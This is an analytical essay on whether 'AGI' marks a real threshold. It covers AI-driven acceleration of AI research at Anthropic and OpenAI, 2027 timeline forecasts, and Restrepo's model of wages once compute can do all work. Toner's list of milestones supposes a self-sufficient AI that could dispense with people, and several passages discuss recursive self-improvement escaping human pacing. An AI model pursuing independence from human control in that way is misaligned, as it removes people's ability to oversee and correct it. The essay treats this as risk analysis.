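Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that there will be no sudden change. Their essay is subtitled "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". This claim depends on their premises about adoption, because a vague threshold would not slow down firms that could adopt AI very quickly. They make an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without much human help. If they are wrong about it, they accept that there might be "some discontinuities in impact" even while wider adoption stayed slow, and they want early warning systems for it. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) kept the exception but insisted that no milestone reached in a laboratory would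 suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may bring large changes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their longer essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they write that calling AI normal is "not to understate its impact", and they count electricity as normal too. In his keynote, Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. He and Kapoor say in the joint essay that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, just as machines took over most physical work, but that people would still have to control AI and decide how to use it.

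"AGI is not a milestone" is more guarded than that. It answers "Maybe" to the question of whether AGI could lead to 10% annual growth over the long run, and says that the outcome depends on what else people do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain this reticence by analogy. At the start of the industrial revolution, it made sense to prepare for an industrial world, but trying to predict computers would have been futile. Many readers of "AGI is not a milestone" seem to have mistaken its refusal to estimate the size of the effect for an estimate that the effect is small.

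The joint essay defines "strong AGI" as something like humans in the cloud: AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. In their biggest concession, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if someone developed and deployed such a system within a decade, things "would not be normal at all" and their framework would have failed. They doubt that this will happen because they think strong AGI is a property of a system and its surroundings together, so nobody could finish building it in a laboratory.

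Part of their confidence therefore comes from how they use the term "AGI". DeepMind's definition counts only capability, which leaves open how fast AGI would spread from the laboratory. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point. In an interview, Narayanan described a not-too-distant future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. Such an AI seems close to AGI, even if it only gave advice.

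AI 2027 doesn't predict an overnight jump either. It expects progress to be continuous but to accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. It disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how fast progress will be, and arguments about thresholds can't settle that. In 2025 both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but the Navier–Stokes proof has already shown them wrong, at least in mathematics. Yet the September in which both the proof and Astra appeared was quiet. Narayanan and Kapoor underestimated the capability, but the gap between capability and visible effect was about as wide as they had said.

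### Two economists' questions: institutions and growth

The economist Tyler Cowen was among the commentators who thought o3 was AGI, but by July 2026 he was less attached to the term. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) said he was not convinced the concept was well defined and that he saw strong AI as "a continuum rather than a discrete point". He compared the transition to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one until philosophers argue over whether it is the same ship.

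Cowen nevertheless expects people to have to rebuild practically every human institution, which he calls the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken. For example, he supposes that two-thirds of the London lawyers, bankers and consultants who did well by going to good schools and following the rules might lose that position over 20 to 25 years. The United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well, and he expects AI to take less time than that, but much more than the year or two that some people at Anthropic have suggested to him.

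In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had looked for the effect of AI in the GDP figures and couldn't find it. Nor could he find the effect of earlier technologies he considered transformative, such as computers and mobile phones. They had spread and improved so gradually that their effects blended into the same steady growth. The first iPhone, for example, didn't have an App Store. He expected AI to follow the same pattern and growth to stay at about 2% a year. Yet he also thought that, even with steady growth, life would change greatly. The world would be "extremely foreign", and people would probably lose their understanding of what was happening, and then their control over it.

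Patel did not accept the forecast. He replied that the industrial revolution had no single key invention if you look closely at 1770 or 1870, but growth still rose from about 0.2% a year to about 2%. That increase cuts the time an economy takes to double from around 350 years to about 35. The industrial revolution is the best historical counterexample to the inference that a change without an exact date can't be large, since historians can't name the day it began but nobody doubts that it mattered.

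Patel also thought that AGI would differ from computers or phones because it would add billions of workers who could found companies and invent things. Karpathy answered that computing had replaced labour too, and that Patel was assuming a sudden "human in a box" when real systems would manage some tasks and fail at others. That may be true of real systems, but a system that fails at many of the tasks is not what Patel meant by AGI. Zvi Mowshowitz likewise objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy is partly denying the premise. Moll and Imas (2026) take a position in between in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. They accept an explosion in capabilities and suggest growth of 4–5%, which would bend the GDP curve very visibly.

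### How a smooth rise can cause a sudden switch

In that October interview, Karpathy talked of a "decade of agents" and dismissed the idea that 2025 was their year. Two months later, his own work changed abruptly. He said that coding agents crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025 and set off a phase change in software engineering (The Decoder, *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*). By March he had not written a line of code in months, according to *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026). This is one man's account, and he adopts new tools unusually early, but it describes a sudden change in use that did not depend on any system having become AGI that month.

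This can happen without a sudden leap in capability. Suppose an insurer employs people to process claims (the numbers here are invented). A person costs $20 per claim and gets 2% of claims wrong, and each mistake costs $100 to fix, so the expected cost is $22 per claim. An AI system costs $2 per claim but makes many more mistakes. Its error rate falls by four percentage points every year.

| Year | Claims the AI gets right | Expected cost with AI | Expected cost with a person | Share of claims the insurer gives to AI |
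|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | $32 | $22 | 0% |
| 2 | 74% | $28 | $22 | 0% |
| 3 | 78% | $24 | $22 | 0% |
| 4 | 82% | $20 | $22 | 100% |
| 5 | 86% | $16 | $22 | 100% |

The success rate improves by the same amount between years 3 and 4 as in any other year, but use rises from none of the claims to all of them. The claims staff would therefore notice a change in year 4 that a plot of the success rate wouldn't show.

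Let *w* be the cost of the person per claim, *r* the cost of running the AI per claim, *c* the cost of a mistake, *h* the person's error rate and *f* the AI's. In general, the insurer saves money by switching to the AI when *r* + *cf* is less than *w* + *ch*, or equivalently when *f* is less than *h* + (*w* − *r*)/*c*. In this example, that threshold is 0.02 + 18/100, or 20%.

Only *r* and *f* describe the AI. If the staff cost $28 per claim, the insurer would switch in year 2. If a mistake cost $400, the AI would need to get 93.5% of claims right, and the insurer would not switch until year 7. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that there is no single level of capability at which the effects begin. But it also shows that one firm or occupation can change suddenly even when capability rises at a constant rate.

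Whether AI changes a whole economy gradually depends on when firms switch to it. Firms differ in what they pay and in what their mistakes cost, and many will take years to change their procedures even when switching would save them money. If they switch at scattered times, the total effect is the smooth curve that Karpathy expected. But many could switch at about the same time, because so many buy from the same few AI companies. One improvement to one model, such as a reliable long-term memory, might make AI the better choice in hundreds of occupations within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that someone still has to build a product for each field. That is a good reason to expect some fields to switch later than others, but it doesn't guarantee that the process will take decades.

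### What calls for action

Their conclusion about declarations still holds up well. A declaration adds very little to the test results and prices that a company publishes anyway. The insurer in the example would learn nothing from hearing that its supplier had reached AGI, but a great deal from trying the system on a few hundred old claims each year. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something similar when they tell businesses to run careful experiments on their key processes.

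Forrester advises the opposite. It suggests that firms write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard in place of "frontier model" and says this should change what the next planning meeting is about. The label may well get the attention of executives who have ignored AI so far, but they would still need to know the error rate.

Even if a declaration that AGI has arrived calls for no action, reaching a particular level of capability can. OpenAI delayed Astra's release because the model met a written definition of dangerous cyber ability. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities can call for action when they ask for early warning of recursive self-improvement. A threshold on a continuum can be a good basis for deciding when to act, provided that people say what they are measuring and why it matters.

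Toner's proposal follows this approach. She thinks that anyone who predicts a "phase change" should name the milestone that will cause it, and she offers four:

- fully automated AI research and development, which could lead to an intelligence explosion;
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses;
- self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for energy or chips and could therefore dispense with them;
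- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it.

These milestones are vague too. There is no agreed test for consciousness, and "as adaptable as people" will lead to arguments about which people to compare AI with. But each milestone is tied to a specific consequence and mechanism, so a dispute about whether AI has reached it is at least about something specific. The milestones could also arrive in almost any order. For example, a laboratory might automate its own research while its systems still depended entirely on power stations run by people.

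Toner suggests that people who only mean that AI has a long way to go should say so, or use the word "superintelligence". She admits that this word is just as fuzzy, but it still refers to something far enough away that the fuzziness does little harm. The same was once true of "AGI". Irving compares this to a driver who can say she is going to the Bay Area when she leaves Chicago, but needs a street address once she is in Oakland. Toner thinks that AI was close enough to need more precise terms as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense and below human level in most others.

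The best case for keeping the term "AGI" starts from that same generality. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the writer Robin Sloan announced in January 2026 that AGI had arrived, adding "When exactly it arrived, we’ll never know" (Sloan, 2026). In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Sloan argues that the key word is "general". Engineers trained every earlier landmark system for a particular purpose, such as playing Go or predicting protein shapes. They trained language models for a purpose too, but the models turned out to be useful for a vast range of others. That is a real difference between kinds of technology, and "AGI" is a reasonable name for it even if we can't say exactly when it arrived.

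Generality also matters to the economic argument, which a list of separate milestones might obscure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people whose tasks AI takes over to move to tasks that it can't yet do. That has worked with narrow machines such as the loom, which couldn't do the weaver's next job, but a sufficiently general system could. The joint essay concedes this about strong AGI, which by definition would be better than people at switching to new tasks as AI automated the old ones. Toner's milestone of human-level adaptability describes this ability more precisely, but it is also the part of her list closest to what most people have always meant by AGI.

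## Whether AI that does AI research is the threshold that matters

Fully automated AI research is the first milestone on Toner's list. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any capability threshold will bring sudden effects, but they make an exception for AI that improves itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-improvement could come before or after AGI. A system could be very good at designing and training neural networks but bad at running a law office. A system that met DeepMind's definition of "Competent" AGI might do research only as well as a median professional, which would be of limited help to a laboratory of exceptional researchers.

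### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

AI systems do some of the work of AI research, such as proposing ideas, writing code and interpreting experiments. That work produces better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same chips. A laboratory then uses these algorithms to train a new model, which does more of the next round of research, or does it better.

When AI does AI research, each round of improvement adds research capacity but also uses up the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Progress speeds up only if capacity grows faster than the work each improvement requires.

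Suppose AI does all the research at a laboratory and takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its software (the numbers here are invented). The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. They will finish the next doubling in 9 months if it takes 1.5 times as much work, or in 15 months if it takes 2.5 times as much.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
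|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 36.6 |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 2.5 times | 12 months | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 29.3 | 98.5 |

If *d* is the factor by which the work grows, each doubling takes *d*/2 times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates when *d* is below 2, which means that doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency. When *d* is 1.5, any number of doublings would fit within 48 months, so efficiency would in theory become infinite in that time. Some physical limit would stop it first, but perhaps only after many doublings. When *d* is 2.5, progress slows down even though AI still does all the research.

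A nuclear chain reaction has the same kind of threshold. The value of *d* might drift from 2.1 to 1.9 without anyone noticing, but progress would fade at 2.1 and accelerate at 1.9. While people still do much of the research, the loop is weaker, because doubling the number of AIs doing research doesn't double the total number of researchers.

People who study this loop call it a software-only singularity if progress keeps accelerating without extra chips. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tom Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in around a year if a software-only singularity happens. The prediction leaves open whether one will happen.

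### Chips and waiting time

AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips multiplies the speed of progress by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

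That is enough to reverse the result in the table's top row. Each doubling there takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, and capacity now grows by a factor of only 1.46, so the doublings take 12 months, then 12.3, then 12.6. The explosion has become a very gradual slowdown, even though ideas are no harder to find than in the table. The exponents are rough guesses, though, and the example assumes that better software gives the laboratory more AI researchers but not wiser ones. If the new models also wasted fewer experiments, the loop could still accelerate.

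Training time is another limit. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. A laboratory that had to test each important idea at full scale could hardly double its efficiency in less time than that. It could go faster if small experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic has published a scenario of full AI self-improvement in which only compute limits the pace. Even then, progress would depend on how quickly people can build chip factories and power stations, at least until AI could build them too.

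### Code, ratings and research at Anthropic

Anthropic most often quotes figures about code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* covered an earlier figure. A securities filing that Infobae reported in October put Claude's share at over 90% by September 2026. According to the filing, engineers also contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

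Nobody thinks that Anthropic's research therefore goes 45 times as fast, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before, and some of what AI writes isn't good enough to use. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests, according to its *Notes*.

The volume of code is still informative. In the second quarter, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that individual researchers could therefore plausibly be working more than twice as fast. Suppose a researcher used to spend half her time coding, and every experiment needs fixed amounts of code and other work. If coding took no time, she could spend all her time on the other work and run twice as many experiments, but that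 would only double the amount of code. An eightfold increase means she has started to use code differently, perhaps by testing ideas she would once have dismissed. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. In the same example, once coding takes almost no time, the bottleneck becomes choosing experiments, waiting for chips and checking results.

Choosing experiments is therefore the more interesting skill. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

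In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic's broadest estimate was that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge who led a task. The rise is too large to dismiss as a rating error, but we can't infer from it how much faster research went, because Claude's share of the work may not match its share of the progress.

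### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on it, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on unreleased models, compute and staffing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

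The main measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

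The 80% figure is much less certain, and readers can't check it because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also reported no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) In METR's favour, its staff had not expected substantial acceleration. Outside METR, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

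Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from the doubled pace to the help that each researcher must be getting. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her calculation runs as follows:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double.
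2. Better algorithms take both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally and only labour has sped up, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary factor is higher still, perhaps 10.

Cotra imagines each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but such reports are unreliable, so the agreement is weak support. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

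The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast make AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

Tadepalli disputes the assumption about compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more chips for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, tripling both labour and experiment compute makes research three times as fast, but tripling labour alone makes it only 1.8 times as fast, so AI's help accounts for less than half of the gain. Tadepalli thinks something like this happened at Anthropic, and puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. If he is right, the loop exists but is expensive because it needs more chips, and anyone who can restrict their supply can slow it down.

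Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of speed-up. According to Cotra, the policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as capabilities advancing at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with automated research plausibly explaining the difference. In early November Anthropic said in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thinks it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

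Doubling the pace is not the same as crossing the threshold in the table, because a laboratory could double its speed once with excellent tools and then stay at that speed for years.

### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) and urged other developers to adopt the measure for shared safety standards. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text before it learns to follow instructions.

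*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss figures for 13 models, all scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity, the form of loss that OpenAI used, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. From February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

Abilities did not appear evenly along that scale. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, according to Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese report on Pachocki's post. Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8, and at about 0.76 models began to regularly produce pioneering results on open mathematical problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A steady fall in loss can therefore bring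 sudden changes in what a model can do, with or without a feedback loop.

The bend doesn't show that AI caused the faster progress. The LessWrong commenter gw offers a more ordinary explanation that fits the dates. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Brockman then described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas, and used chips it already had. That would produce a steep fall for a while, then a return to a slower one.

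Some also doubt the measure itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into units, and that OpenAI admits the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

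Two broader indices of capability show no matching break in trend. METR suggests this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as written reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this only as a hypothesis, but if it is right, a model could predict text much better without gaining as much on tasks that require long reasoning.

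The loop should speed up AI progress, but a speedup alone would not show that the loop caused it, because progress has sped up before for other reasons. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recounts that when Anthropic's Mythos Preview model improved unusually fast, the company interviewed the people involved and credited human research rather than AI assistance.

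### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project made the large change to its forecast on 10 November, before OpenAI published its loss data. The project forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All its forecasters now expect this in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

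Their starting point is METR's assessment, from which they calculate that AI makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They then use several methods to extrapolate:

| Method | When the superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
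| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain the explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match today's 1.7 times | February 2027 (median) |

Nearly all the rows depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Tadepalli is right about compute, the 1.7 is too high and several of the dates should all be later. Lifland and colleagues' full model also gives later dates when they require it to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

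The forecast has also moved a lot in a short time. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. Even their most aggressive model at the time gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November. In July they had judged progress on measurable predictions to be about 75% as fast as in their AI 2027 scenario, according to an update to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). By November they estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of that scenario.

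METR's report is strong evidence, so it should change a forecast. But a model that gave the present situation so little probability can't predict next year precisely. It seems fair to treat a self-accelerating loop in 2027 as a serious possibility and to give very little weight to the particular months in the table.

### What an outsider would see

The clearest sign that the loop is accelerating would be a rate of improvement that keeps increasing. If Anthropic's models improve in 2027 at the same doubled rate as in 2026, AI has given research a large boost, but the loop isn't accelerating. If the rate doubles again, and then again in less time, the loop is probably accelerating.

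An outsider would also need to know what went into the models. If capability accelerates while the supply of chips for training and experiments grows at its old rate and the company hires no faster, the likely cause is better software, and the obvious explanation for that is AI systems doing research. If spending on chips jumps at the same time, as Tadepalli suspects it did, the cause is much less clear. Companies seldom publish how much compute they use for experiments, so this is hard to check from outside. Prices are a rougher clue, because better algorithms should make it cheaper to reach any given level of performance.

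Much of the change would be hidden from the public, and shops, hospitals and offices would look the same while it happened. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of improvement. The acceleration appears when the company's unreleased models are included. If laboratories kept their best systems for their own research, the public might see ordinary releases for months and then a very large improvement, or an unexpected result such as the Navier–Stokes proof, which also came from an unreleased model.

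Regular publication would narrow that gap. On 4 December Kaplan responded to OpenAI by releasing Anthropic's loss curve. The two companies' numbers are hard to compare directly, because a loss score depends on the text and on how a model divides it up. But an outsider can track whether each company's curve keeps getting steeper.

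## Jobs and wages when machines can do all work

In most economic models where AI can do every job, people are still paid to work. A computer that does one person's work can't do something else at the same time, so people are worth paying for as long as computing is scarce. The level wages would reach, and how they would change on the way there, differ across models. In several of them, the owners of machines end up with nearly all the income.

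### AGI as a recipe

The most general of these models comes from Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn compute into any kind of work that people do. This definition is broader than most recent ones because it includes physical work, which AI would do by controlling machines.

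Restrepo assumes that each kind of work can be done with some finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute, though limited at any moment, keeps growing without bound.

Under the first assumption, automation is possible but not necessarily worthwhile. Restrepo doubts that many patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI therapist knew them perfectly, never tired and was available at any hour, though many people think therapy requires a human. But such a system might need an enormous amount of compute, and human therapists may then keep their jobs because therapy is expensive to automate.

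He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become ever more valuable, if the economy is to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, science, logistics and national security. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, without a huge rise in its price. He suggests this includes arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics. He says these lists are only illustrations, since the boundary will depend on what people want in the future.

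Restrepo's main result is that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work. People may do some of it too, but only supplementary work can stay entirely human. Compute can do all work and keeps growing, so total output can grow without limit. If one kind of bottleneck work were left entirely to people, the amount of it would be fixed, because the number of people is fixed. Either the economy would stop growing, or one more hour of that work would become so valuable that it would be worth moving compute into it.

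### Why comparative advantage does not reserve work for people

A common reassurance is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. The economist David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that a country can gain from trade even with a country that is better at producing everything, if each specialises in what it is relatively good at. By the same reasoning, AI would do the jobs where its lead over people is greatest, and people would do the rest.

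In the slides for *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo uses bread and wine to explain why this fails. Suppose an economy produces only meals, each with one loaf and one bottle (the numbers are invented). Each of its 25 workers can make either a loaf or a bottle in a day. AI needs 1 unit of compute to make a loaf and 4 to make a bottle, so people have a comparative advantage in wine.

With 25 units of compute, specialisation leaves nothing unused. AI bakes 25 loaves and the workers make 25 bottles of wine, which gives 25 meals. If compute grows to 100 units and only people make wine, AI can bake 100 loaves, but there are still only 25 meals and 75 loaves are left over. It is better for AI to bake 40 loaves and use its other 60 units to make 15 bottles, which gives 40 meals.

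The workers still make only wine, as comparative advantage predicts, but AI can make wine too. Ricardo's theory allows for this because a large enough country can produce both goods itself.

### The wage and the labour share

If all work is bottleneck work, Restrepo shows that output in the long run is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

*Q* is the amount of machine compute. *H* is the compute needed to replace all the workers, with each doing the work that is hardest for machines to copy. *A* is the output from one unit of compute. In the example, a meal takes 5 units of compute, so *A* is 1/5. Replacing each of the 25 winemakers would take 4 units, so *H* is 100. With 100 units of machine compute, the formula gives (100 + 100)/5, or 40 meals.

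Before AGI, machines and people usually multiply each other's output, as when a better tractor makes a farmer more productive. Once AGI has taken over the bottlenecks, their outputs only add together, so extra compute no longer makes a worker more productive.

A worker earns the value of the compute they save. A winemaker saves 4 units of compute a day, enough to produce 0.8 meals, so the daily wage is 0.8 meals. The labour share is *H*/(*Q* + *H*).

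| What AI can do | Machine compute | Meals per day | Daily wage in meals | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Bake bread only | 100 | 25 | 1 | 100% |
| Bake bread and make wine | 100 | 40 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Bake bread and make wine | 9,900 | 2,000 | 0.8 | 1% |

Between the last two rows, output grows fiftyfold while wages stay the same. Workers are no poorer, but all of the growth goes to whoever owns the compute.

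Better recipes raise workers' wages if AI improves only at other people's work, but lower them if it improves only at the workers' own. If AI came to need half as much compute for everything, each worker would save half as much compute, but each unit would buy twice as many meals, so the wage would stay at 0.8 meals. If AI improved only at winemaking, the workers' own job, so that a bottle took 2 units, the wage would fall to 0.67 meals. If it improved only at baking, so that a loaf took half a unit, the wage would rise to 0.89 meals.

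Supplementary work doesn't provide growing wages either. Actors and hotel staff, for example, would keep their jobs only while employing them costs less than the compute that could replace them. Restrepo presents it only as an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work will never be automated, but Lichtenberg (2026) turned this into a prediction in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*. If most of today's work turns out to be bottleneck work, AI will do most of it.

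### How much compute there is

Even a complete recipe would change little without a great deal of compute. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, based on an estimate for early 2023, and the capacity of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. The world's computers could then replace between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, but there are about 3.5 billion workers. (Lichtenberg's article gives 10¹⁸ as the figure for all human brains combined, which would mean that computers had overtaken humanity long ago.)

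Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world's AI computing capacity on 31 March 2026 at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so the total is about 4 × 10²² operations a second. That is forty times Restrepo's figure and equivalent to between 40,000 and 4 million human brains. If someone published a method for building AGI and these were the only chips, the labour share in Restrepo's formula would still be about 99.9%.

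*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If total AI computing capacity kept growing at that rate, it would match the combined capacity of the world's workers' brains in about seven years on the low estimate of a brain's capacity, and in about twelve on the high one.

These calculations are illustrative, and the brain figures are their weakest part. The model's results depend on how much compute AI needs to do a person's work, which may have little to do with how much the brain uses. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that a simple sum takes a computer one operation but probably takes a brain the equivalent of billions. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) for each word fragment needs about 10¹³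 operations a second to write 50 fragments a second. If a system of that size could do everything a worker does, today's chips could already do as much work as the whole workforce, and the labour share would be about half. The effect could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to enormous, because nobody knows how much compute AI would need to replace a worker.

### Gradual and abrupt transitions

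The path to this long-run state depends on whether compute or recipes are scarcer. Restrepo analyzes both extreme cases, assuming for simplicity that all work is bottleneck work.

If compute is scarce, the change is gradual. AI can already do many jobs, but firms wait to automate them until they have enough chips to make it worthwhile. Total wages rise throughout. Pay in a particular occupation may fall for a while as AI takes over some of the tasks, but workers have time to move to others. In the bread and wine economy, the wage rises from 0.5 to 0.8 meals and never falls.

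If recipes are scarce, the change is abrupt because firms have enough chips to use each new ability as soon as it appears. Suppose AI learns to bake first. Wine then limits the number of meals, so an extra winemaker makes a whole extra meal possible, and the wage rises to 1. Spare chips are worth nothing because they have no use. When AI learns to make wine, the wage immediately drops to 0.8, even though output jumps. Restrepo shows that wages always drop this way when AI learns the last task that only people with a particular skill could do. Until then, they earned a premium for being the only ones who could do it.

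There are signs of both today. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for the output of AI models seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, which suggests that compute is scarce. Lichtenberg thinks the sudden leaps in AI's abilities look more like the abrupt case. Each can be true of different jobs. AI can already write most software, so the supply of chips may limit how much software work firms automate, but firms can't yet automate plumbing, however many chips they have.

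Restrepo also argues that scarce compute should go to science first, because discoveries make all other compute more productive. If compute does go to science first, people could still be running shops and offices for some time after AI became able to run them.

### What Restrepo's critics dispute

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) wrote *Discussion*, the formal response to Restrepo's paper. They praise the model but doubt that it describes the world workers would face.

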